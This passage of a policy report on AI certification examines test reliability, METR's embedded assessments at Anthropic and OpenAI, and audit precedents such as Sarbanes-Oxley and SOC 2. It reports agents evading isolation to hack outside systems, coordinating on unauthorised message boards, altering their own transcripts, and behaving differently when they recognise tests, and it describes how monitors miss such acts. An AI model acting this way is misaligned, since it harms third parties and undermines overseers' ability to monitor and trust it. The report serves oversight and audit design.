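Scoring caused further differences. On one test of attempts to bypass safeguards, Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI accounted for mistakes by its automatic grader. On tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more false answers. The ranking of the two companies' models on these tests therefore depends on whether a refusal counts as a failure.

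Even one company's tests can give different rankings of the same models. Anthropic used two AI auditing agents. One staged long conversations based on 250 prepared prompts, and the other devised its own tests, mostly short exchanges. o3 did better than the Claude 4 models in many of the first agent's tests, but did not do so in the second agent's tests.

### Why a repeatable test can still mislead

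Assessors who agreed on every detail and always got the same score could still all be wrong. In the joint exercise, the instructions for one hacking challenge listed a file as "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", and this caused four of ten attempts to fail. Any institute that used the same challenge would reproduce the error.

A keyword search also found signs of a faulty test environment in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Agents could often solve these challenges another way, so the faults did not cause every failure, but the scores may still understate what the agents can do. In a test for dangerous capabilities, an understated score makes a model look safer than it is.

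A score may also measure something other than what its name suggests. In the tests on fraud and data leaks, an agent could fail a harmless task by doing something harmful, but also by refusing the task or being unable to operate a tool. Agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks in English, so a low "pass rate" partly reflects incompetence. Some agents could also have passed without resisting a hidden malicious instruction, because they copied it as ordinary text without recognising it as an instruction.

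The choice of benchmark had the largest effect on the hacking scores. With a modest allowance of text, Model F succeeded in more than half of its attempts on one benchmark, but neither model scored much above 5% on the other, which consists of professional-level challenges. The coding-agent developer's rule requires strong safeguards for a model that completes more than 20% of a set of simulated attacks. Model F would therefore need them if the first benchmark were used, but not if the second were.

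Anthropic tested OpenAI's models through the service for developers, so its findings may not hold for ChatGPT, which can have extra instructions and filters. Both companies also designed scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, so a model that resorts to blackmail in 9% of them would not necessarily blackmail 9% of its users.

Models that recognise a test create a harder problem. Seah and colleagues found at least two English cases in which one agent seemed aware that it was in a simulation, and five for the other. In one task, the user told the agent to invent an identity and apply for a US social security number. The agent complied, then remarked that such simulations should be used responsibly. These counts include only cases where the agent wrote something that suggested this awareness.

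That agent may have behaved worse because it thought nothing was real. Another model might behave better because it thinks someone is grading it.

Two models can get the same score and still differ in real use, as in the earlier example. The better score can even go to the less safe model. If a model recognises a share *s* of tests, its measured refusal rate is

measured rate = *s* × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − *s*) × (rate when it does not).

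Suppose model A recognises 60% of tests and refuses every dangerous request in them, but refuses only 90% of dangerous requests otherwise. Its measured refusal rate is 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 90% = 96%. Model B recognises 20% of tests, also refuses every dangerous request in those, and refuses 93% otherwise, so its measured rate is 94.4%. Model A scores higher, but model B is safer in real use, provided that neither mistakes real use for a test.

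To correct the scores, the assessor would have to know which tests each model recognised. Some models reveal this in their written reasoning, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

### What common protocols could fix

Common protocols help most when assessors have made different technical choices. In the first joint exercise, shared debugging reduced the largest gap on the mathematics test from 6.5 percentage points to 1.6. A protocol could also fix the number of attempts, require testers to confirm that every task is solvable, and state whether a refusal counts as a failure. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes also suggests that testers register their methods in advance and agree on how to report negative results.

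But identical settings are not always fair, because a set-up built for Claude can put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. Seah and colleagues recommend adjusting some settings for each model before the full test. A protocol may therefore need to standardise assessors' effort rather than the settings, for example by giving every assessor two days to find the best settings for each model and requiring them to publish what they tried.

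Protocols can resolve only part of the disagreement between assessors. Clearer criteria should help them judge an agent that starts a crime and then stops to ask a question, because a certification scheme can define this as a failure. The scheme could also specify whether an agent may send medical details to a doctor. Assessors would then agree more often, but the certificate's value would depend on how sound these rules were.

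Better measurement science is needed to find out whether a model has recognised a test and whether test results predict what happens after release. Developers may already have some of the data for the second question. They could use their logs to count the dangerous requests each model answered after release, then compare those counts with the models' scores on a refusal test. If models with better scores answered just as many dangerous requests, the test would not be worth standardising.

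## What outsiders found in developers' internal records

To compare test scores with behaviour after release, someone would have to go through a developer's logs. Since 2025, outside researchers have examined internal records at several frontier developers, and in 2026 Anthropic searched its own records for incidents it had missed. The accounts of these reviews are the most direct evidence of what an assessor would find in a developer's records.

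METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, did most of the outside work. Some of this work consisted of embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two. METR tested part of Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026, and in July and August it investigated an incident at OpenAI with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting more embedded assessments.

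The table compares those two assessments with an earlier document review. The details come from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), its short notice about its work at Anthropic (2026), and its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

| | Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, July–August 2026 |
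|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Anthropic's argument that two models posed little risk of sabotage | Some of the systems that monitor and secure its internal AI agents | The behaviour of agents that hacked another company |
| Outside staff | A small team | One person | Three people |
| Time | 20 August to 28 October | Three weeks | Six days on site, over three visits |
| Records and people | The unredacted report, an internal critique of it, sample test data and written answers; one structured employee interview | Substantial access to relevant systems and information; staff available for questions | Over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning; nine researchers |
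| Missing access | No direct way to verify Anthropic's computing estimates | METR mentions no refusals | No use of the main model involved and no direct access to infrastructure data |
| Publication | Anthropic reviewed the text and changed nothing, but METR could not publish some of its answers | A 26-page report went to Anthropic, a redacted version went to some METR staff, and the public first got a short notice | OpenAI could redact non-public information, and METR could tell readers if that removed anything important |

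### Follow-up questions in the 2025 review

Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to take autonomous actions that would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) withheld some passages from the public version of this argument but showed all of them to METR. It also asked METR to say publicly whether withholding them was right, and METR thought it was.

METR learned most about the reliability of Anthropic's answers from a checklist of assumptions it asked the company to confirm. One was that training had not pushed the models to make their written reasoning look innocent. This mattered because Anthropic's monitors read that reasoning for signs of bad intent. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report.

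Anthropic could evidently find the evidence when pressed. An auditor who had accepted the first answer would have relied on a mistaken assumption, though METR's account gives no sign that anyone meant to mislead.

METR had less success checking the answers independently. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's responses, and Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system. METR completed only one such interview before publishing, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It also had to take Anthropic's estimates of "effective compute" largely on trust. These estimates compare the scale of different models' training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

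METR agreed that the risk was low. Between drafts, the number of significant problems it listed fell from six to three, partly because Anthropic corrected its report. But most of the evidence went up only to 20 August. When METR published its review on 28 October, Anthropic already had two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, that Anthropic's report did not cover.

Anthropic had cited the absence of concerning incidents as evidence of low risk. METR advised Anthropic to put more effort into finding and documenting incidents so that this argument would be more convincing.

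METR has repeated the exercise for newer models, including in early 2026, when it received the unredacted text of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). Reviewers with access to private evidence may still disagree with the developer. In May, METR judged that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research, and expected the company to change the public version (METR, 2026).

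### What a visit adds to documents

During the March 2026 assessment, METR's David Rein spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in a subset of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. He found several that Anthropic had not known about, and the company fixed some of them. According to METR, none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage report.

A reader of Anthropic's documents would probably have missed these weaknesses, because a document can accurately describe how a monitoring system is designed while the running system has faults. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators can't easily assess such risks from documents sent outside the company. But only one evaluator took part and examined only part of the system, so the exercise doesn't show whether another evaluator would have found the same problems.

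In May, METR published a broader report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, titled *Progress Report* (2026). METR tested the companies' most capable internal models and received non-public information, such as how staff used them. Some companies also told it privately about incidents. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start running on a small scale without permission, but could not hide a large operation from an active investigation. It also found that the companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality.

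This assessment comes closer to what a certifier would need, because METR asked four companies about the same subjects. METR also examined each company over a period, which it considers more promising for this type of risk than examining a single model on its release date.

However, METR based some of its conclusions on what the companies told it, and some on what it called "noteworthy" absences of evidence. A lack of known incidents is informative only if someone has looked for them. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems during a test. Anthropic did not discover this until August, so it could not have told METR about it for the May report.

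### Reconstructing the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July and invited METR and Redwood to investigate at the end of the month.

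They agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The agreement left out whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the breach extended, and whether the company's own investigation and repairs were adequate. OpenAI also chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, so the investigators did not examine earlier events in training. According to OpenAI, agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May. A certifier would want answers to several of these excluded questions.

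The investigators' greatest difficulty was finding out whether they had all the relevant records. OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts on the first visit and about 200 more later, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how complete this set was, METR drew a random sample of 100 messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Of the 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face, METR found the author's transcript for only three, and a more detailed search by OpenAI found six.

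OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack. It traced 25% of them but estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity, because some matches had probably failed. By then, METR had written two versions of its report using these partial transcripts. Both warned that the evidence might be incomplete.

For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simpler and broader search for agents that had used the message board, and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. METR repeated its sampling test and found that the agents in the enlarged set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. But because the transcripts had gaps, METR had only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

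Certifiers could use the same test to check whether a developer's records are complete. If a system leaves two separate records of the same events, an auditor can draw entries from one and look for them in the other. The test can't detect events missing from both records, and it wouldn't work for a developer that had only one.

The investigators also used the fuller records to correct a misreading. Despite having 285 genuine transcripts, they had misunderstood who was doing what until the third visit, because they thought a recurring word in the messages referred to a phase of a project when it was part of an agent's name.

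Other records needed work before the investigators could use them. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the times with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Agents had also altered parts of some transcripts. METR found only small, obvious alterations but could not rule out subtler ones.

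Three people could not read all this material in six days. Most transcripts were very long, so the investigators used about $400,000 of free computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do much of the reading. The model produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which were also hard to check. It missed a large amount of data when preparing one early chart, and in another case it reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

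GPT-5.6 Sol was also a poor choice for an independent analysis, because about 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of the same model. METR noticed that the model tended to accept the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and could not rule out that the model had misled METR. METR said a human with enough time would have produced a more reliable analysis, but could not have finished in the days available.

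METR took no payment for the investigation, but it still had a reason to be careful with OpenAI. It acknowledges that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. A certifier with a legal right to investigate would have less reason to worry about this because it wouldn't need an invitation.

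### How much readers can check

Developers have given outsiders very different amounts of evidence in 2026, and have let them publish different amounts too.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR assessed Anthropic's argument using only the company's internal report (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight.

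In November, METR published a much deeper examination of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The examination took 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and drew on staff interviews and data about unreleased models. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose which important redactions affected them. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

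Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the details would show competitors how to move faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

Secrecy would matter less if an accredited certifier had checked the evidence against a known standard. METR had no common standard to apply and no accreditation body overseeing it, and it negotiated different terms for different engagements.

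Charnock and colleagues propose terms that would bring these assessments closer to an audit. Evaluators would get the same access as employees who do similar work, and a developer would have to give a reason for refusing a request. Assessments would run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators would tell readers whether any redaction affected their conclusions.

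### Anthropic's searches of its own transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to look for similar events in its own cybersecurity tests. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began searching on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and had identified three incidents by the next day.

The search covered 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests had known this.

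The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so Anthropic had held the evidence for about three months. It found that evidence within two days of starting to look. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything either. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs during the tests would have revealed the problem sooner, and that it and its partner could have reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly.

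Anthropic's first search, which was AI-assisted, also missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic found the set in August while assembling transcripts for METR to investigate. It contained the January incident, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Preparing for the outside investigation therefore improved the evidence before METR had published any findings.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included records from its red team, training environments, evaluations outside cybersecurity, and subagents, which an AI agent starts to do part of its work. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious.

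Anthropic had already found all four incidents before it scanned 481 million transcripts, though The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* suggests that finding them required the scan. Anthropic ran the wider search to check whether there were more, and the result is reassuring but not conclusive. A search that detects such incidents only half the time would still find all four one time in 16. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it ran the search.

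Even after finding the right transcripts, Anthropic misjudged them. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend. That description relied heavily on the models' statements that they believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic later reread the transcripts and reran the models from various points with different evidence. It concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have based such strong claims on their statements.

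METR is separately investigating the four incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the incident period, and allows employees to share confidential information. These terms are broader than those of the OpenAI investigation.

### Monitoring before and after

Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations, but according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the tests had finished.

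Samples are a poor way to find rare events. Suppose a company reviews a random 5% of its runs. If six runs out of 141,006 contain an incident, the sample has only about a 26% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance, the company would have to review nearly 40% of all runs, and the reviewer would still have to recognise the incident. An AAL-2 auditor, who also works largely from samples, would face the same odds.

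After the incidents, Anthropic made several changes:

- A classifier (an automated filter) now watches evaluations as they run. If a model tries to get out of the test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.
- A similar classifier runs in higher-risk training environments. By the end of August, some of these environments were still paused.
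- Monitoring after the event now covers most other internal use of its most advanced agents.
- Anthropic asks outside partners who test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify before each test that the environment is isolated, and to monitor runs continuously.

Anthropic also reviewed transcripts of recent internal evaluations. It found configuration faults in its test environments, but none had led a model to compromise an outside system.

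When Anthropic tested its monitors on the three incidents from July, the live monitors caught this kind of behaviour reliably, but a new type of monitor that reads the models' reasoning afterwards missed one of the three. Anthropic ran these tests itself on incidents it already knew about, so the results may overstate how well the monitors would detect something unfamiliar.

### Stored logs and reviewed logs

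A log is stored if the company can retrieve the record of what happened, and reviewed if a person or a tested monitor has examined it for a particular problem and recorded the result. In June 2026, Anthropic had stored logs of the January incident and at least one April incident, but nobody there knew what the logs contained.

A developer can keep its logs and still lose the safety flags on them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports on traffic from about 50,000 people who gave Anthropic feedback on its models. Between May 2025 and April 2026, a faulty setting prevented safety flags on this traffic from being recorded or reaching a reviewer. Anthropic still had the raw conversations but had no list of the ones that needed attention.

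People can also misjudge the warnings they receive. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. To check a review process, an assessor would need to know which records the company searched, what it searched for, how many warnings resulted and what happened to each.

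Those who think certification is feasible with the evidence developers already hold can point out that retained records made the investigations possible. Anthropic could not have identified the January incident in August if it had deleted the transcripts after 30 days. METR could reconstruct a complicated attack by about 700 agents largely from files OpenAI already had. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI needed a new way to measure its models to learn that something had gone wrong.

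The companies needed new tools and a lot of work to make the records useful. Anthropic built a search that could cover hundreds of millions of transcripts, and OpenAI did not supply a nearly complete set until the third visit. Both cases depended on AI reviewers whose error rates nobody had properly measured. The feasibility objection is therefore partly right about measurement infrastructure, although the shortage was mainly in the capacity to review records rather than in the records themselves.

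Anthropic and OpenAI are also among the developers with the best-documented safety processes, and both agreed to let outsiders examine their records. If their routine checks missed serious events, it would be optimistic to assume that less careful companies have reviewed their logs thoroughly. However, the cases are not direct evidence about companies that have never invited an investigator.

A certificate that covered only storage could hide the problem. The base-tier example stated that a developer kept its logs for six months and handled reported incidents under a written procedure. Anthropic could perhaps have met both conditions in June, because nobody had reported the incidents in its logs. The Next Web notes a related difficulty with legal duties to report incidents. These duties begin only when a company knows about an incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents has less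 to report.

A better criterion would require routine review and test whether that review works. METR suggested in 2025 that Anthropic evaluate its monitors on incidents people had already identified. A certifier could go further and place a transcript of a known incident among an ordinary week's logs without telling the reviewers, then record whether they report it and how long they take.

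## What certification in other sectors had to build

Anthropic kept transcripts of serious incidents for months before anyone examined them. Many American companies were in a similar position with their accounting controls when Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Federal law had required these controls since 1977, but many companies had never written them down.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite medicine, green buildings and data security as precedents for tiers of evidence and for demand from buyers. The history of these sectors, and of financial audit and aviation, also helps show how much of the evidence companies already had and how much they had to create.

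### Accounting controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

An internal control is a routine that prevents or catches errors and fraud. For example, a company might have one employee approve a payment and another send it. The bank statement proves that the payment was sent, but not that anyone approved it.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 required the managers of public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting every year, and an outside auditor to give an opinion on the assessment. The Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) detailed rule (Federal Register, 2003) required companies to keep evidence of how they had designed and tested their controls.

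The SEC expected the 1977 duty to keep costs down, much as defenders of AI certification expect existing evidence to do. It forecast an average of $91,000 per company per year over three years, or $1.24 billion a year in total. Because the SEC assumed the work would fall by 75% after the first year, the forecast implies about $182,000 per company in year one. The forecast excluded the auditor's fee for checking the assessment.

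Later estimates were much higher. Financial Executives International (FEI), a professional association, began surveying companies before the first of these audits. Its research foundation, FERF, gives the averages from the early surveys, and Accounting Today describes the companies in the March 2005 survey. The regulator's economists reported what companies had spent before and after a set of 2007 reforms (SEC, 2009).

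| Estimate | Average cost per company | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| SEC forecast, June 2003 | $91,000 a year | All public companies, without the auditor's fee |
| FEI survey, January 2004 | $1.93 million | Expected first-year cost |
| FEI survey, July 2004 | $3.14 million | Expected first-year cost |
| FEI survey, March 2005 | $4.36 million | First-year cost at 217 companies |
| SEC survey, before the 2007 reforms | $2.87 million | Companies that needed an auditor's opinion |
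| SEC survey, after the reforms | $2.33 million | The same group |
| SEC survey, following year | $2.03 million | The same group's expected cost |

These figures are not directly comparable because the 217 companies had average revenue of $5 billion, while the forecast covered every public company, including very small ones. A fairer comparison is with the companies in the 2009 study that had to assess their controls but did not yet need an auditor's opinion. Before the reforms, their average cost was $425,000 and their median cost was $111,000. The forecast was therefore fairly close for a typical company in this group, but some paid much more.

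Companies that needed an auditor's opinion attributed an average of $821,000 to the auditor, and subtracting that still leaves about $2 million. Higher wages can't explain the gap, because the study valued an hour of staff time at $121, while the forecast used $200.

Part of the explanation is that the records did not exist. According to GAO (2006), the audit office of the US Congress, many companies documented their controls for the first time to comply, and some had to repair systems they had neglected. A recognised framework for internal control had existed since 1992 but was not widely used. Of the 158 smaller companies that answered GAO's survey, 128 had hired another accounting firm or a consultant to help. The fees ranged from $3,000 to more than $1.4 million.

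It is debatable whether the repairs were a cost of Section 404. A company that had obeyed the 1977 law would already have paid for them. But if companies would otherwise have kept neglecting their controls, Section 404 caused the spending. The same question would arise if an AI developer had promised to monitor its agents but started only when a certifier asked for the results.

Costs fell with practice, and FEI found that companies spent 35% less in the third year than in the first. In 2007, the SEC and the PCAOB, which oversees auditors, also allowed companies and auditors to concentrate on the controls that mattered most for accurate accounts. The SEC study found that average costs fell by a further 19% between the year before the reforms and the year after, but it found no clear fall in the cost of complying for the first time. The reforms seem to have mainly reduced the cost of repeating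 the work.

Small companies paid more relative to their size. In 2004, the smallest companies that complied paid their auditors a median of $1.14 for every $100 of revenue, compared with $0.13 at the largest. These fees covered the whole audit, and GAO had data on only 66 of the smallest companies. In 2010, Congress permanently exempted most small companies from needing the auditor's opinion. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) found that when companies in a sample of 98 lost their exemption, their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, and then roughly levelled off.

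In the SEC's survey, 73% of respondents said compliance had improved their internal controls. But most saw no effect on their ability to raise capital, and most of those who compared costs with benefits thought the costs were greater. Investors, lenders and other users of company accounts were more positive in interviews.

### SOC 2 reports

In a SOC 2 report, an accountant gives an opinion on how a service company protects its customers' data. A Type 1 report covers the design of the company's controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months.

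Suppose a software company says that a manager checks every quarter who can open customer files. For a Type 1 report, the written procedure and the current list of permissions may be enough. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also needs records of the checks, such as a note from April confirming that someone who left in March no longer has access. If the company never recorded its checks, it can't honestly create the records afterwards. It has to start keeping them and wait for the audit period to pass.

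The same distinction applies to AI. A developer could write a procedure for reviewing its agents' logs this week and convince a certifier that it is sensible. To certify that staff followed the procedure for six months, the certifier would need dated records of reviews from that whole period, not just the stored logs.

### Certificates that relied on the company's evidence

In March 2026, a dispute broke out over Delve, a start-up that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 audits. In *Delve*, an anonymous whistleblower called DeepDelver alleged that the company gave customers fabricated evidence of board meetings, tests and processes that never happened. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes further allegations, including that Delve's platform generated audit conclusions before the observation period ended and marked controls as effective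 when evidence of access reviews or logging was missing.

Delve denies the claims. It says independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that the supposed evidence consisted of standard templates. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, says such practices are probably not the norm but that there is no way to tell how widespread they are.

The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, is concerned about some firms that rely too heavily on outside software and produce identical risk assessments, sample sizes and reports for different clients, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). Such audits do not meet professional standards. One file may look fine on its own, so reviewers who see warning signs may compare several, often about five, from different partners at the firm.

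Aviation had a more serious failure. As Brundage and colleagues recount, the US aviation regulator had delegated so much work that Boeing itself certified 96% of the 737 MAX's parts. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator's interests, but in internal surveys 39% reported undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Managers often overruled technical experts who objected. After the two fatal crashes, a 2020 law limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened protection for whistleblowers.

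Enron paid its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. The firm was therefore checking work it had helped to design, for a client it could not easily afford to lose. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricted such consulting, but companies still pay their auditors. PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly criticised audits that follow procedures without enough attention to detail.

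An auditor's opinion can also be wrong without such a conflict of interest. GAO describes a 2023 study of companies that later had to correct their accounts. Auditors had warned about the controls at 34% of them during the period of misreporting or the year before. The other 66% had received favourable opinions, which the auditors revised only after the problem became public. Auditors therefore missed most of these cases, even though they had decades of shared accounting rules to work with. The study doesn't show how often favourable opinions are mistaken, because it selected companies whose accounts turned out to be wrong.

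### Buildings, aircraft and medicines

LEED gives green buildings credit in several areas, including energy, water and materials. A building can reach one of four levels without a perfect score in any area. Papakonstantinou and colleagues suggest that an AI system with strong safety and transparency could likewise earn an entry-level certificate before there is long-term evidence of its effects.

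An architect can predict how much electricity a new building should use, but nobody can measure its actual use until people move in. Suppose the architect predicts 100 units per square metre and the building uses 140 because tenants run their equipment all night. A certificate for the design might still be accurate, but it would be a poor guide to the building's effect on the climate.

The building's owner can at least find out how much electricity it uses, because it would have a meter with or without certification. A certifier who wanted outcome evidence would need the bills and a fair comparison with similar buildings, but no new instrument. Few of AI's effects on people are already measured this way.

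Aviation regulators required new evidence rather than relying on records that airlines happened to keep. They require airliners to carry recorders that can survive a crash, because ordinary flight paperwork can't show what happened in the last minutes before one. Airlines must also report accidents and major incidents. Before an aircraft enters service, real pilots must test it in simulators and in the air to produce evidence about how people and the aircraft behave together.

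Medicines required even more new evidence. A manufacturer knows what is in a pill and has laboratory results, but this information can't establish whether patients recover because of the pill. Since 1962, US law has required manufacturers to show through controlled studies that a drug works. In the usual design, some patients take the drug and others take a placebo or an existing treatment. Standardising the manufacturer's files could not replace the trial, because without it there would be no comparison group. After approval, regulators collect reports of side effects that the trial was too small or too short to reveal.

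Papakonstantinou and colleagues want to borrow medicine's ranking of evidence, which runs from expert opinion through observational studies to randomised trials and reviews of many studies. They do not ask AI developers to meet the standard of clinical trials. But even an observational study needs data on what happened to patients, so a developer's records of its model's answers would not count as observational evidence.

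### Where the comparison with AI is weak

**AI systems change faster.** The SEC first proposed that managers evaluate their controls every quarter. Of the 25 commenters on this proposal, 21 opposed it, many because of cost. The rule in the Federal Register instead requires a full evaluation once a year and a quarterly check for changes that could materially affect the controls.

An annual certificate for an AI product would soon be out of date, but the developer's procedures can be more stable. A rule that no model goes on sale without a safety committee's approval might stay the same while the committee reviews ten models, and an auditor could sample those ten decisions the way financial auditors sample payments. Section 404 and SOC 2 are therefore better precedents for certifying how a developer works than for certifying what a particular model does.

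**AI has fewer settled measures.** The SEC required companies to judge their controls against a framework that was unbiased, reasonably complete, relevant, and able to produce consistent measurements. The joint exercises by government institutes suggest that many AI tests would fail the last condition.

The first year of Section 404 went badly even though a framework was already in place. The PCAOB did not finish its auditing standard until March 2004, when many companies were already partway through the first year it applied to. GAO reported that auditors interpreted the standard inconsistently and that too few staff had experience testing controls. An AI scheme would have to train its assessors while experts still disagreed about what to measure.

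**AI certifiers would have few clients.** The United States had about 10,000 public companies in 2005, which could share the cost of writing standards and training auditors. Even in that market, Enron's importance to its auditor compromised the audit. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers. A certifier that lost one of the three leading developers might lose a third of its income from frontier clients. A reviewer who suspected the certifier of copying conclusions from one client to another would also have few files to compare.

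Certifying deployers would be more like ordinary accounting, because thousands of insurers, hospitals and retailers might want certificates for similar AI products. That would give auditors more practice and make them less dependent on any one client. But deployers' records are also the least well known.

These differences may affect who carries out the audit. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, mostly in the United States. Government bodies were more involved where risks were uncertain and serious for outsiders, information was sensitive, and claims were expensive to verify. In aviation, government bodies help design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence under government supervision.

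On this basis, Stein and colleagues recommend that governments take part directly in safety-critical tests of advanced AI, especially those that look inside a model. They think private firms could handle most audits of governance and security, as well as tests that need only a model's answers. Their study describes who does the work in each sector but does not measure which arrangement works best.

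### The pattern at each tier

At the base tier, AI certification most resembles Section 404 and a Type 2 SOC 2 report. Leading developers have minutes, test results and logs, just as companies in 2002 had ledgers and bank statements. Many would still have to create evidence about those records: a written description of each control, proof that someone tested it, and dated reviews of the logs. None of this requires a scientific advance, so the existing-evidence reply is right that the tools exist, but it is too optimistic about the work involved. American companies had already been required to keep proper controls for 25 years, and they still found the first year of Section 404 compliance expensive.

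The dollar figures from Section 404 do not transfer to AI, but the pattern of costs might. Designers of a certification scheme should expect high costs in the first year, lower costs once developers have the records and assessors have practice, and a larger relative burden on small companies. They should also expect a delay, because a developer that started recording its log reviews today could not get a six-month certificate before next summer.

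For claims about benefit, the higher tiers resemble drug approval, because the evidence has to come from new studies, such as a trial of the AI tutor in schools. Aviation is the closer precedent when the concern is a rare accident or a company hiding what it did. The tamper-evident logs that Brundage and colleagues want for the most demanding audits have a similar purpose to a flight recorder.

The LEED scheme for buildings shows that certification can have several levels, but its higher levels rely on things people could already measure, such as electricity use. In medicine, trials became routine because companies could not legally sell a new drug without them. Developers could legally sell AI systems without a voluntary certificate, so customers or governments would probably have to demand outcome evidence before most developers paid to collect it.

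## What laws and existing certification schemes already require

Governments have begun to require evidence from frontier AI developers, mostly about catastrophic risks and hardly at all about benefits. These laws are a rough guide to what legislators think someone can check today, since a legislature that requires an audit presumably expects auditors to be able to carry it out. However, lobbying also affects which requirements stay in the final law.

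| Law | Main records | Who checks | Against what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety framework, a report on each new model, incident reports | A private auditor, every year from 2028 | The Act and the developer's own framework |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | A new state office, without a compulsory audit | The Act, the developer's own framework and any rules the office makes |
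| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Much the same | State officials, without a compulsory audit | The Act and the developer's own framework |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Audit reports and supporting documents, kept for ten years | Registered auditors, if a company hires one | State law, or methods that the auditor proposes |
| Connecticut HB 5222, October 2027 to March 2031 | Verifiers' data and annual reports | Up to five approved verifiers, if a company hires one | Risk levels and metrics that the verifiers propose |
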